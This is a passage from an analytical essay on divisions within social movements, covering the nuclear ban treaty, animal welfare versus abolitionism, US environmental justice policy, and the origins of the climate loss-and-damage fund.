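In 1984 Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a summer workshop on nuclear strategy. She then spent a year observing strategists at a university centre for defence technology and arms control. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987), she described the language of these men, many of whom she liked. They called dead civilians "collateral damage" and used "clean" for bombs that released more of their energy as blast and less as radiation.

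When Cohn asked a question in plain English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed the question was. Once she had learned the jargon, they took her seriously, but she found she could no longer say what she wanted to. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", meaning a balance between weapons. Strategists discussed whether missiles would survive an attack, so a question about whether people would survive sounded like a change of subject.

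Expertise could exclude activists without formally barring them. Anyone willing to learn the specialists' technical language could join their discussions, but learning it meant accepting their definition of the problem. For example, a calculation of how many warheads it takes to destroy 100 silos leaves out everyone who lives near the silos.

Men could break the rules too. In a later essay, Cohn quoted a physicist whose colleagues were pleased to have lowered their estimate of an attack's immediate deaths from 36 million to 30 million. He blurted out that they were talking about 30 million human beings. Nobody answered or even looked at him, and he told Cohn that he "felt like a woman."

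In 2019 Heather Hurlburt and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, published interviews with 23 women who had worked in nuclear security over four decades. Their report, *The "Consensual Straitjacket"*, described a small, closed field that rewarded conformity. Women described harassment and having to prove knowledge that colleagues assumed men had, and the report called this extra effort a "gender tax".

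Those women stayed in the field despite unfair treatment, and it did not turn them into abolitionists. Most had made their careers inside official nuclear policy. The interviews covered people who succeeded, not those who gave up, so theField's strongest dissenters may have left early. Still, hiring more women into nuclear policy would not necessarily bring it closer to the activists' position.

### A treaty without the nuclear powers

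Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. By 2010 many of the countries without nuclear weapons had lost patience. They began what diplomats call the humanitarian initiative, to draw attention to what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on this in 2013 and 2014. Doctors, relief workers and climate scientists gave evidence, and the first conference concluded that no country or international body could cope with the immediate emergency.

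The initiative changed which expertise counted. Cohn had found that strategists' language had no place for victims, but the initiative focused on them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that grew out of a doctors' organisation and began work in 2007, pressed governments to follow the conferences with a ban.

The ban's supporters also changed how decisions were made. Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty work by consensus, so any nuclear power can block a text, but supporters negotiated the ban under the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was adopted on 7 July 2017, with 122 countries in favour, the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The nuclear powers and nearly all of the allies they protect stayed away. ICAN won that year's Nobel Peace Prize, and the treaty took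 effect in January 2021.

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, was among the treaty's most careful critics. He wasn't hostile to abolition, and in 2008 he and the physicist James Acton had written a study of how it might work. In *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2017), he asked how countries that rely on nuclear weapons to prevent a major war would prevent one after a ban, and who would verify disarmament and punish cheats. Other critics added that a campaign based on public pressure would affect democracies more than it would Russia, China or North Korea.

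Supporters replied that a ban usually comes before elimination. Governments outlawed biological weapons, landmines and cluster bombs while many countries still had them, and the stigma then discouraged their use. The treaty leaves the details of verification to a later authority because only countries with nuclear weapons can negotiate them usefully. In 2022 its members decided that any nuclear power that joins will have at most ten years to destroy its arsenal, and they later appointed a scientific advisory group.

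This answers the charge that the treaty's supporters ignored verification, but not Perkovich's question about deterrence. The landmine comparison has also become less reassuring. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack, so a stigma can fade when a government thinks it needs the weapon.

### Expertise, nationality or belief in deterrence

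Some senior specialists supported the nuclear ban treaty, which suggests that expertise was not the dividing line. William Perry, a mathematician and former US defence secretary, welcomed it as a step towards making nuclear war unacceptable. So did Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, who had earlier worked for the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility. In 2020 two former secretaries-general of NATO signed an open letter asking American allies to join the treaty.

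Nationality explains the division over the nuclear ban better than expertise does. No nuclear-armed country has joined the ban, and support is strongest in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and the Pacific. Wealth doesn't explain the division, since Austria, Ireland and New Zealand are rich and were among the ban's leading supporters. None of those three depends on American nuclear weapons for protection. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, does depend on them and hasn't joined.

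Sweden is the most useful case because it changed its position while its wealth and expertise stayed much the same. It voted for the treaty in 2017. Two years later, after the United States warned it about military cooperation, it decided not to sign. In 2024 it joined NATO, an alliance that relies on nuclear deterrence. Sweden's need for allies explains these choices better than any change in what Swedes knew about nuclear weapons.

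Belief in deterrence therefore explains most of the rift, though governments may adopt the belief because they need nuclear protection. The two sides can share a final goal and still disagree. In 2007 Perry, Shultz and two other veterans of American security policy called for a world free of nuclear weapons, achieved through gradual steps that keep deterrence working until the end. Ban supporters think deterrence prevents governments from taking those steps. History provides little decisive evidence, because nobody knows whether the nuclear powers have avoided a major war since 1945 because of their weapons or partly by luck.

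### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, although Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. For the first time in more than half a century, the two largest arsenals had no agreed limits. Nuclear testing had also become an issue again in October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said these would not involve nuclear explosions.

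Both global treaties had review conferences scheduled for 2026 in New York. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's was set for April and May, and the ban treaty's first was set for 30 November to 4 December. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's previous two reviews, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document. The ban treaty's members, of which there were 74 full ones by late 2025, find it easier to agree because none of them has nuclear weapons to give up.

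The loss of limits on nuclear weapons has given arms controllers and abolitionists more to agree on. Neither group wants explosive tests to resume, and abolitionists who once complained that arms control protected the arms race now have reason to regret losing those limits. In July 2025, Nobel laureates and nuclear specialists met in Chicago and called for continued restraint on testing and new talks between Washington and Moscow. Both wings could support similar demands in 1963 and 1982.

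The same danger has led other specialists to the opposite conclusion. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by the US Congress advised the country to prepare for a larger nuclear force, because it might have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Germany and Norway, both NATO members, sent observers to the ban treaty's first two meetings but not to the third, in March 2025. People who believe that nuclear weapons prevent war want to rely on them more when Russia is more threatening, while those who think deterrence will eventually fail see the threat as a reason to disarm sooner.

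## Can a movement split over goals alone? Animal welfare and animal rights

For decades, animal advocates have argued over whether to campaign for better treatment of farm animals or only for an end to using them. Both camps seem to draw on much the same kinds of people, so differences in membership probably don't explain the split. Goals don't fully explain it either, because some of the most bitter arguments are among people who all want animal farming to end but disagree about whether reforms bring that closer.

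### What people owe to animals

Traditional animal welfare campaigners accept that people may eat animals and experiment on them but oppose unnecessary suffering. They count getting hens out of cages as a success even if farmers still kill the hens when they stop laying.

In *Animal Liberation* (1975), the philosopher Peter Singer argued for equal consideration of interests, which means giving similar interests the same weight regardless of species. A pig's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person, but this does not require treating them equally, since a pig has no interest in voting. Singer is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by their consequences for everyone they affect. He condemned factory farming because it sacrifices animals' most important interests to people's taste for meat, but his theory does not forbid every use of animals, and he has supported reforms that reduce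 suffering.

Tom Regan objected that adding up consequences could justify harming one individual whenever others gained enough. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that some animals are "subjects-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, memories and a welfare that matters to them. He held that such animals have a value of their own, so nobody may treat them as mere resources. Regan concluded that animal farming should end, even where farmers treat their animals well.

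Gary Francione, a law professor at Rutgers University, thinks that the ability to feel is enough to give an animal the right not to be property. According to a law journal's review of his 1996 book, *Rain Without Thunder*, he had already argued that the law cannot protect property from even its owner's trivial interests and forbids only uses of animals that are inefficient for their owners. In the book, he used this argument to criticize the animal movement, accusing its leading groups of "new welfarism", meaning that they claimed to want abolition but pursued it through welfare reforms.

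### Francione's case against reform

His argument has three main premises:

1. Using animals is wrong in itself, however well people treat them.
2. Welfare reforms make people more comfortable with using animals.
3. Effort that advocates spend on reform is lost to abolition.

Francione (2012), in *The problems of animal welfare and the importance of vegan education*, bases the moral premise on animals' right not to be treated exclusively as a means to human ends, and regards veganism as the only position consistent with it. He gives examples of misplaced comfort in *A Short Essay on the Meaning of “New Welfarism”*, on his website, Abolitionist Approach. He writes that decades of campaigning against fur have suggested that fur is worse than wool, and that people who protest against foie gras go on eating steak and feel morally better for it. His complaint about lost effort is another case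 of the distraction argument, made here by the challengers.

No experiment can test whether using animals is wrong, but the answer affects how much the other two premises matter. Suppose that animal farming would end in 50 years without reform, and that a reform would immediately cut every animal's suffering by a fifth but delay the end by *d* years. Measured in years of unreformed farming, total suffering is 50 without the reform and 0.8 × (50 + *d*) with it, so the reform reduces total suffering if the delay is under 12.5 years. But for someone who objects to use itself, any delay makes things worse, because the reform does not reduce the number of animals in use.

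The lawyer Steven Wise, in *Thunder Without Rain*, compared the dispute to the one between opponents of American slavery who hoped it would gradually disappear and those who demanded immediate emancipation. He shared Francione's aim of ending animals' status as property, but thought advocates had to accept some inconsistency between their methods and that goal to achieve it. Francione rejects this in *A Movement That Moves Backward*, where he calls new welfarism both morally and practically unsound. Proof that reforms speed up abolition would therefore answer only his practical objection.

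### Do reforms make people complacent?

The most direct test found little sign of complacency. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms*, randomly assigned 1,520 American adults to read about companies' promises to buy cage-free eggs, about hens in cages, or about traffic jams. They then measured opposition to animal farming on a seven-point scale, with questions about measures such as banning slaughterhouses and factory farms.

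People who read about the promises scored 0.14 points higher than those who read about traffic. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 points lower to 0.35 points higher. A large increase in complacency is therefore unlikely, at least straight after reading one article. Contrary to what Francione's argument implies, readers of the cage-free article were also more supportive of further reforms, and less likely than the traffic group to believe that farmed animals are treated well.

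The comparison with the article about caged hens is more relevant to the premise about lost effort, because advocates who publicise a reform could have publicised the cages instead. The caged-hen article significantly raised opposition to farming, by 0.23 points compared with the traffic article. It may raise opposition slightly more than good news about reform does, but Harris and colleagues could not establish a difference between the two.

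In *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs*, Espinosa and Treich (2021) compared welfarist messages with abolitionist ones and found that both weakened people's justifications for eating meat. But they detected a possible backlash against the abolitionist message when they measured actions such as donating or signing a petition. If that backlash also occurs outside the laboratory, moving effort from reform to abolition might achieve less than Francione expects.

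Shoppers' behaviour is harder to interpret. Jayson Lusk found that news coverage of a 2008 Californian ballot measure against cages probably increased demand for cage-free and organic eggs and reduced demand for other eggs. Reformers can count this as progress, but the shoppers were still buying eggs, which is what Francione warned about. In a poll for PETA's *New Poll Cracks Deceptive ‘Cage-Free’ Egg Labels* (2026), 49% of Americans wrongly believed that cage-free hens can always roam outdoors. Labels can evidently give shoppers false comfort, though a ban on cages may do so less, because it removes the worst product instead of offering a nicer one beside it.

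Some abolitionists have changed their minds about reform without giving up their goal. *The Radical Welfarists vs. the Moderate Abolitionists* is by a former organiser with Direct Action Everywhere, an abolitionist group, who once saw incremental reform as a betrayal of animals. The organiser began to reconsider when a friend argued that cage-free eggs cost more to produce and so might shrink the industry. Hundreds of hours of interviews and focus groups with meat eaters then suggested that the public doesn't share activists' distinction between welfare and abolition. People put dogs and chickens in separate moral categories, so a campaign to abolish greyhound racing may do less for chickens than a modest reform on egg farms. This is one person's account, but it shows that empirical beliefs can decide which side someone takes.

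### What the cage-free campaigns achieved

American farms had about 148.8 million cage-free hens on 1 July 2026, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). USDA's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts the total number of hens laying eggs for eating at 312 million, so about 48% were cage-free. The share was 12.9% in 2017 and 24% at the end of 2021, according to Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production*.

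Cage-free farms can still be grim. PETA says a hen may have as little as one square foot in a windowless shed with tens of thousands of others. But The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* says a caged hen has less room than a sheet of paper, so even one square foot is at least 50 percent more space. A cage-free hen can also walk, perch and spread her wings. These improvements don't reduce the number of hens that farmers use, which is the number an abolitionist cares about.

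Most companies whose cage-free egg pledges have come due say they kept them. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reports that companies had fulfilled 92% of pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) objected that this figure counts companies rather than hens, so it would overstate progress if the companies that use the most eggs had failed to keep their pledges.

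The pledges due in 2025 have gone worse. The supermarket chain Kroger missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, names ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2% of its American hotels met its commitment but none in Greater China did. At its last count, Unilever had reached 100% in Europe and North America but only 7% in Asia and Oceania, and it said it would end its global commitment.

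The change had other causes besides pledges. Ten American states have cage-free laws, and Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* warns that such laws may explain some of the increase in corporate promises. But Informa Markets expected bans on selling eggs from caged hens to cover only about a quarter of Americans by 2026. Nearly half of hens are now cage-free, so pledges or consumer demand probably also contributed to the change.

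The laws have faced repeated challenges. Pork producers objected to California's rules on pigs, but the Supreme Court upheld the state's law in 2023. In 2025 Nevada suspended its law for several months because bird flu had made eggs expensive. The US Justice Department sued California the same year, arguing that federal law overrides the state's egg rules. The European Union banned the barest cages in 2012 but still allows larger ones with perches and nests. In November 2026 Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering* still urged the European Commission to propose stronger legislation by the end of the year.

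Several European countries that regulated farm animals' welfare later banned fur farming altogether, so any complacency the reforms caused did not prevent those bans. But no country has come close to abolishing animal farming, so nobody can say whether cage-free laws bring abolition closer.

### Who is on each side

Nobody seems to have surveyed welfare reformers and abolitionists separately, so the claim that they are demographically alike rests on studies of the whole movement. Faunalytics' *Faces Of Advocacy* summarises research that found that animal activists were mostly white, female, educated and middle-class or richer. Faunalytics also surveyed 161 advocates for *The State Of Animal Advocacy In The U.S. & Canada*. Most were female and very few were Black, though Faunalytics suspected that its recruitment had missed many Black advocates. The best-known thinkers on both sides, Singer,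 Regan and Francione, are all white men.

People of color have criticised the movement as a whole. Sentient Media cites a survey of 13 animal welfare organisations, with 1,584 employees in total, in which 62% of the organisations had no Black employees. Faunalytics interviewed advocates of color for *From Performative To Transformative*, and some complained of "white veganism", a concern for animals that ignores racism, farm workers and people who can't afford vegan food. Of 211 American farmed-animal groups, only 20% mentioned social justice or diversity in their missions.

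This criticism resembles the one that women of color made of mainstream feminism, but it doesn't divide welfare reformers from abolitionists. Either kind of group can be all white or refuse to work on anything but animals. Faunalytics treats the dispute between welfarism and abolitionism as a division of opinion, separate from exclusion. If the available surveys are a fair guide, a lasting rift can form without a strong demographic difference between the sides, and recruiting more people of color would address the complaint about exclusion rather than the rift.

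Status divides the movement more clearly, although credentials have little to do with it. First Things' *Every Sparrow that Falls* describes Francione's 1996 charge that national groups were centralising their work and squeezing out grassroots activists. Large donors have since favoured professional campaigns against companies. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, began making grants for cage-free campaigns.

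A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Cage free in the US* guessed, after five minutes' thought, that effective altruists' money was more than 85% responsible for the campaigns' gains. The commenter also recalled that animal advocates were not very excited about cage-free work at first, and thought that most of the funding would not have come from anyone else. If so, the grants took little money from abolitionists, though they may still have drawn staff and volunteers towards reform. The grants can't have caused the rift, because Francione's book came out 20 years earlier.

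Zald and McCarthy observed that similar groups often fight hardest, which fits this case well. Francione aimed much of his criticism at groups that said they wanted abolition, because they were competing for the same activists and, in his view, teaching them the wrong lesson. This closeness may explain why the two sides argue so bitterly, although their different advice comes from disagreement.

### Coexistence without repair

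Agreement on the goal has not reconciled Francione with the rest of the movement. In 2022 hundreds of philosophers signed the Montreal Declaration on Animal Exploitation, which condemned animal exploitation as unjust and called for closing slaughterhouses, but Francione published an essay explaining why he had not signed. By then he had concluded that the movement no longer wanted abolition and had returned to the old belief that people may kill animals if they do it compassionately.

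Other advocates move between the camps or treat them as a division of labour. The Faunalytics interviews refer to welfarism as the "inside game" and abolitionism as the "outside game". Some protesters now occupy corporate offices to demand cage-free eggs, combining the tactics people expect of radicals with a modest demand. But the two camps show little sign of sharing money or ending public attacks. In September 2026 PETA urged shoppers to choose vegan alternatives to cage-free eggs, while The Humane League was pressing companies to buy cage-free ones.

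The argument reopened in January 2026 with a campaign called "Forget Veganuary", named after the charity that invites people to try a vegan diet each January. FarmKind, a charity that raises money for farm animals, ran the campaign and told people who were unwilling to give up meat that they could donate instead. The campaign's public face was Toni Vernelli, Veganuary's former head of communications. GB News' *Former Veganuary cheerleader quits to run meat-eating campaign* (2025) quoted her as saying that vegan ideology was "actually damaging" to the goal of reducing suffering. The philosopher Carlo Salzani replied sarcastically that FarmKind was telling people to carry on eating meat, send some money and consider their moral crisis resolved (Salzani, 2025).

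Veganuary knew that a campaign was coming but, according to its statement on *ClimateDoc's Shortform*, had no part in shaping or approving the message. FarmKind later estimated that the campaign raised $16,700 to $59,300. It admitted that the campaign had caused unproductive controversy among animal advocates, but it still believed in asking meat eaters for help.

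## Did official recognition heal the environmental rift? US federal policy since 1992

American environmental justice activists got the federal government to adopt their demand as official policy, which few challengers achieve. The government gave some of them advisory posts in the 1990s and promised them billions of dollars in the 2020s. But recognition did not settle their disagreements with the big conservation groups. Most of that recognition also depended on presidential orders, which a later president revoked in two days.

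### From a workgroup to a presidential order

Activists and academics were also pressing the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, in 1990, the year of the open letters to the conservation groups. EPA's head, William Reilly, responded by convening an Environmental Equity Workgroup, whose work Hill describes in *Addressing the Problem*. In 1992 the workgroup reported that poor people and minorities were more exposed to some kinds of pollution, and EPA opened an Office of Environmental Equity. The next year EPA created an advisory council that included activists, academics, state officials and company representatives. Richard Moore, whose group had written to the Group of Ten, later chaired the council.

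President Clinton's *Executive Order 12898*, signed on 11 February 1994, required each federal agency to identify and address any "disproportionately high and adverse" effects of its work on the health and environment of minority and low-income populations. Agencies also had to write a strategy for doing so and open their decisions to more kinds of people. But the duty applied only as far as "practicable", and the order set no limit on how much pollution a neighbourhood could be exposed to. An agency could study a landfill's effects, consult the neighbours and still approve the landfill, then plausibly claim to have complied.

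Nobody could sue an agency for ignoring the order. In its closing sections, Clinton described it as "intended only to improve the internal management of the executive branch" (White House, 1994). Presidents routinely add a clause like this. An executive order instructs a president's subordinates, and generally only an act of Congress can give the public a new right to sue. Representative John Lewis and Senator Al Gore had introduced an Environmental Justice Act in 1992, but Congress never passed it.

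Clinton's memorandum pointed agencies to two existing laws that did allow lawsuits. One requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and Clinton told them to include the effects on minority and low-income communities. Courts can review those studies, and in 2004 a federal appeals court reviewed one for a new runway at Boston's Logan airport, though it sided with the government. The other, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination by anyone who receives federal money, including the state agencies that issue most pollution permits.

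### The Supreme Court narrows civil rights claims

Title VI looked more useful to activists because EPA's regulations under it forbade practices with discriminatory effects, whatever the motive. Officials who approve another waste plant in a Black neighbourhood seldom write down a racist reason, but residents can often use a map to show the effect.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court barred private lawsuits to enforce those regulations, which left enforcement to the government. Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval, who spoke Spanish, argued that this had the effect of discriminating by national origin. Five of the nine justices held that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, and that individuals can't sue to enforce regulations that go further.

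The ruling affected a pollution case almost immediately. On 19 April 2001 a federal judge had blocked a cement plant in a mostly Black and Latino part of Camden, New Jersey. The state had checked the plant against general air-quality standards but had not considered whether its effects would differ by race. The Supreme Court decided *Sandoval* five days later. The judge then relied on a different legal basis, but an appeals court rejected it that December, and the plant went ahead.

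Residents who could not prove intentional discrimination now had to ask EPA to act for them. EPA made its first final finding of discrimination in January 2017, on a 1992 complaint about a wood-burning power station in Flint, Michigan.

Gauna (2015), in *Federal Environmental Justice Policy in Permitting*, saw some reason for optimism in EPA's newer work on Title VI. The most ambitious attempt to use Title VI came in Louisiana, where residents of an industrial corridor along the Mississippi, joined by the Sierra Club, complained about how the state regulated pollution. In 2022 EPA reported initial evidence of discrimination. Louisiana sued, EPA dropped the investigation in June 2023, and in 2024 a federal judge barred the agency from enforcing its disparate-impact regulations against the state.

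### Weak procedures, cleaner air

*Failed promises* (Konisky, 2015) is the fullest assessment of the order's first two decades, with chapters on permits, pollution standards, economic analysis and public participation. In The Conversation's *Environmental justice big ambitions little action*, Konisky summarised its conclusion as "far too little has been achieved". A later review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, agencies had agreed in 2011 to write justice plans and keep them up to date, but some had never written one and others had stopped updating theirs.

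These are mostly assessments of what officials did. Over roughly the same period, the air got cleaner, and it improved most where Black people lived. Currie, Voorheis and Walker (2020), in *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?*, measured this for fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs. They used other researchers' daily estimates for each square kilometre of the mainland United States from 2000 to 2015, which combined satellite images with ground monitors and other data. They matched these estimates to the home blocks of people who had answered the 2000 census's long form or the annual surveys that followed it.

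The average gap in exposure between Black and non-Hispanic white Americans fell from about 1.6 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.54. Differences in income, education and household structure explained almost none of the original gap, and people moving house explained very little of its decline. The gap narrowed because the air in areas with larger Black populations improved faster.

To find out why, Currie and colleagues studied a national limit on fine particles that took effect under the Clean Air Act. They compared changes in newly regulated areas with changes elsewhere to estimate how much the regulation had lowered pollution at each level, from the cleanest places in the country to the dirtiest. They then accounted for how many Black and white people lived at each level. By this calculation, the Clean Air Act caused more than 60% of the narrowing.

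The Clean Air Act's limit on fine particles takes no account of race, but it narrowed the gap by forcing a clean-up of the dirtiest areas, where Black Americans were more likely to live. The big environmental groups had spent decades lobbying for laws like the Act and suing to enforce them. For this one pollutant, those methods probably did more for racial equality than the procedures the justice movement had won. The study can't show what Clinton's order contributed, though, because the order applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected places for comparison. The order may also have influenced how officials enforced the Act.

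Progress was also smaller in relative terms. Black Americans started with more pollution, so although their exposure fell by more, the percentage fall was similar to that of white Americans. A 40% drop in pollution everywhere would shrink a gap of 1.6 micrograms to 0.96 without changing the ratio between the groups. The real gap shrank by two-thirds, more than a uniform cut of that size would produce. Currie and colleagues concentrate on the absolute gap because health depends on the level of exposure. They also warn that satellite-based estimates tend to be too low in very polluted places, so the true gap may have been larger throughout.

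The activists of 1990 had complained about more than fine particles. A national air standard does nothing about PCBs in a landfill or uranium in groundwater, and it gives residents no say over where the next plant goes.

### Forty percent of the benefits

President Biden made much larger promises. In January 2021 he signed an order that set a goal, called Justice40, of directing 40% of the benefits of certain federal climate and environmental investments to disadvantaged communities. The figure resembled a target in New York's 2019 climate law, which a coalition of justice, labour and environmental groups had campaigned for. Justice and environmental groups had therefore partly repaired the rift before federal recognition, and their cooperation helped bring that recognition about.

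A share of benefits is harder to check than a share of spending. If the government pays for an electric bus route through a poor district and a rich one, someone has to decide how much of the cleaner air and quicker travel belongs to each. The administration published a tool to track its progress, but Grist expressed doubts about it in the title of a 2024 article, *Biden’s Environmental Justice Scorecard Offers More Questions Than Answers*.

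The government also had to decide which communities qualified. EPA already had a mapping tool, EJScreen, that combined pollution data with residents' income and race. For Justice40, the White House built another tool, which left out race because officials expected opponents to challenge any racial criterion in court. Under its main rule, a neighbourhood was eligible if it ranked in the worst tenth nationally for a burden such as air pollution or flood risk and in the top 35% for its share of people on low incomes.

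Many activists objected, since the 1987 church study had found that race predicted the location of waste facilities better than income did. The tool still picked out many communities of color, because the burdens it measured are more common there. But a middle-income Black neighborhood beside a refinery could fail the income test. Currie and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real weakness, because income explained little of the Black–white gap in exposure.

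In April 2023 Biden signed a broader order, 14096, which strengthened agencies' duties. WLF Legal Pulse (2023), a publication of the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, pointed out that the order ended with the usual clause saying it created no enforceable right. The conservative Manhattan Institute complained in *How Biden’s Environmental Justice Agenda Hurts Economy and Environment* that Biden had realigned federal spending priorities "without congressional approval". That was a fair description of the orders, but Congress had approved the money in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which included about $3 billion for Environmental and Climate Justice Block Grants. According to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Coalition Sues EPA to Restore Funding for Environmental Justice*, the grants funded or were due to fund more than 350 projects, including pollution monitoring, lead removal and electric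 school buses.

Official recognition also gave the challengers a formal role in advising the president, but it did not bring their view of climate policy any closer to the mainstream one. Moore co-chaired Biden's White House advisory council on environmental justice, which in 2021 listed carbon capture, nuclear power and carbon markets among things that would not benefit communities. The Inflation Reduction Act then subsidised carbon capture and nuclear power. The Natural Resources Defense Council welcomed the law as a historic step on climate, while the Climate Justice Alliance opposed it.

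### What Trump could revoke

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's orders of 2021 and 2023. The next day he revoked Clinton's order, which had lasted almost 31 years, including Trump's first term. In February, EPA took EJScreen offline, though outside researchers put up a copy. In March, the agency announced that it would close its environmental justice offices in Washington and all ten regions. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own regulations against discriminatory effects.

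The grants were harder to cancel because Congress had created them, which gave recipients grounds to sue. EPA began ending the programme in February 2025. Non-profits and cities sued, and in May Judge Richard Gergel in South Carolina ordered the government to restore 32 grants made under several laws. An appeals court overturned his decision in January 2026. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Sustainability Institute v. Trump*, the court regarded the claims as essentially contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Grantees can seek damages there, but damages would not restart the programme.

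The appeals court left open another argument, that the government had unlawfully ended a whole programme that Congress required. Gergel accepted that argument for the block grants on 11 June 2026. He ruled that Congress had told EPA to keep the money available until September 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Termination of Billions in Green Grants Struck Down in Court* (2026). EPA still released nothing, so on 22 July he ordered it to revive the programme until the funds expired on 30 September. Borst (2026) reports in *EPA appeals court order reviving $3B in climate justice grants* that EPA said the money and staff were already gone.

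Clark (2026) reports in *Appeals court sides with EPA on climate grant pause* that on 20 August the appeals court voted two to one to suspend Gergel's order while it considered the government's appeal. Weeks before the deadline, the grantees asked the full court to reconsider and asked Gergel to pause the deadline. According to Inside Climate News' *Underserved Communities Again Ask Courts to Restore Justice Grant Funding*, they warned that the government might win simply by letting the deadline pass.

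A second case, a nationwide class action for grant recipients, has moved even more slowly. A judge in Washington dismissed it in August 2025, and an appeals court revived it on 21 July 2026 without deciding who was right. *DC Circuit revives EPA climate grants case ahead of bigger funding brawl* (Guillén, 2026) explains that the lower court must first decide whether Congress ended the dispute in 2025, when Republicans took back the programme's uncommitted money.

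Funding was also vulnerable for reasons other than the justice label. About $20 billion in grants from the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, which finances clean energy more generally, is frozen too. *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports an agreement in August under which the money will stay frozen during the appeals.

General pollution law has lasted better, but it is also vulnerable. In 2025 Trump gave dozens of power stations and chemical plants two-year exemptions from some Clean Air Act standards, and EPA asked a court to strike down the tighter limit on fine particles that it had set under Biden. Even so, EPA could not remove that limit without a court ruling or a new rule, while Trump could end Clinton's order with a signature.

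### Who defended the programmes

Mainstream and justice groups did fight the cancellations together. The plaintiffs in the *Sustainability Institute v. Trump Amended Complaint* (2026) include Earth Island Institute, a conservation organisation founded by a former head of the Sierra Club; Leadership Counsel for Justice and Accountability, which works with poor communities in California; and the cities of Baltimore, Nashville and San Diego. The class action's plaintiffs include the Deep South Center for Environmental Justice, an Alaska Native village and a county in Michigan, according to e-mc2.gr's *First-of-a-kind US class-action lawsuit would force EPA to reinstate $3bn climate program*.

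Some of their lawyers come from the environmental mainstream. Earthjustice's *Nonprofits, Tribes and Local Governments Sue Trump Administration* lists Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center among the four organisations that filed the class action. Earthjustice was called the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund until 1997. In 1990 the activists complained that big groups acted in their communities without answering to them, but in this case the justice groups are the lawyers' clients, and the lawyers need their consent.

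The plaintiffs had all lost money, so they had reason to sue together even if they disagreed about much else, such as carbon markets or nuclear power. Zald and McCarthy would also expect separate organisations to cooperate against a common threat. The two sides had worked together before there was a federal programme to defend, as when the Natural Resources Defense Council joined the case against the Vernon incinerator. Recognition probably did help, by giving them the same grants to protect.

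Justice groups have also sued over issues other than their own funding. In October 2025 a Houston group led a challenge to one of Trump's proclamations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Donald Trump*. The challengers asked a judge to enforce the Clean Air Act as written by stopping EPA from applying the proclamation's exemption for chemical plants.

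## Did the loss-and-damage fund reconcile the climate movement?

The fund did not bring climate campaigners together, because mainstream climate groups and climate justice groups were already both demanding money for the victims of climate change about ten years before governments agreed to create it. Their agreement may have helped to bring it about. The governments that run the fund still disagree widely about whether rich countries owe the money, how much they should pay and who should control it.

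### Why rich countries feared the word "compensation"

"Loss and damage" means the harm that climate change does despite efforts to cut emissions and adapt. Governments have never agreed on an official definition. SEJ's *Climate Loss And Damage Fund Exists, But The Money Doesn't* (2026) includes slow changes such as rising seas and spreading deserts as well as floods and heatwaves, and allAfrica's *COP31* (2026) adds lost lives and cultural heritage. If the sea destroys a village despite its sea wall, the loss includes the graveyard, which no payment can replace, as well as the houses.

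In 1991, while governments were negotiating the UN climate convention, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance pool on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States. Rich countries would fund it, with half of each country's contribution based on its share of their combined income and half on its share of their combined carbon dioxide emissions. A country with 40% of the income and 50% of the emissions would have paid 45% of the cost. Islands could claim once the sea had risen past an agreed level. The proposal borrowed from a treaty on nuclear accidents, under which governments share the cost of compensating victims. Negotiators dropped the pool and left only a brief mention of insurance in the convention.

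Under the islands' plan, the polluters would have paid the premiums and the victims would have made the claims, which is close to legal liability. A government that gives aid can choose the amount and stop when it likes, but if it pays compensation, it implies that it did something wrong, and other victims can ask for the same.

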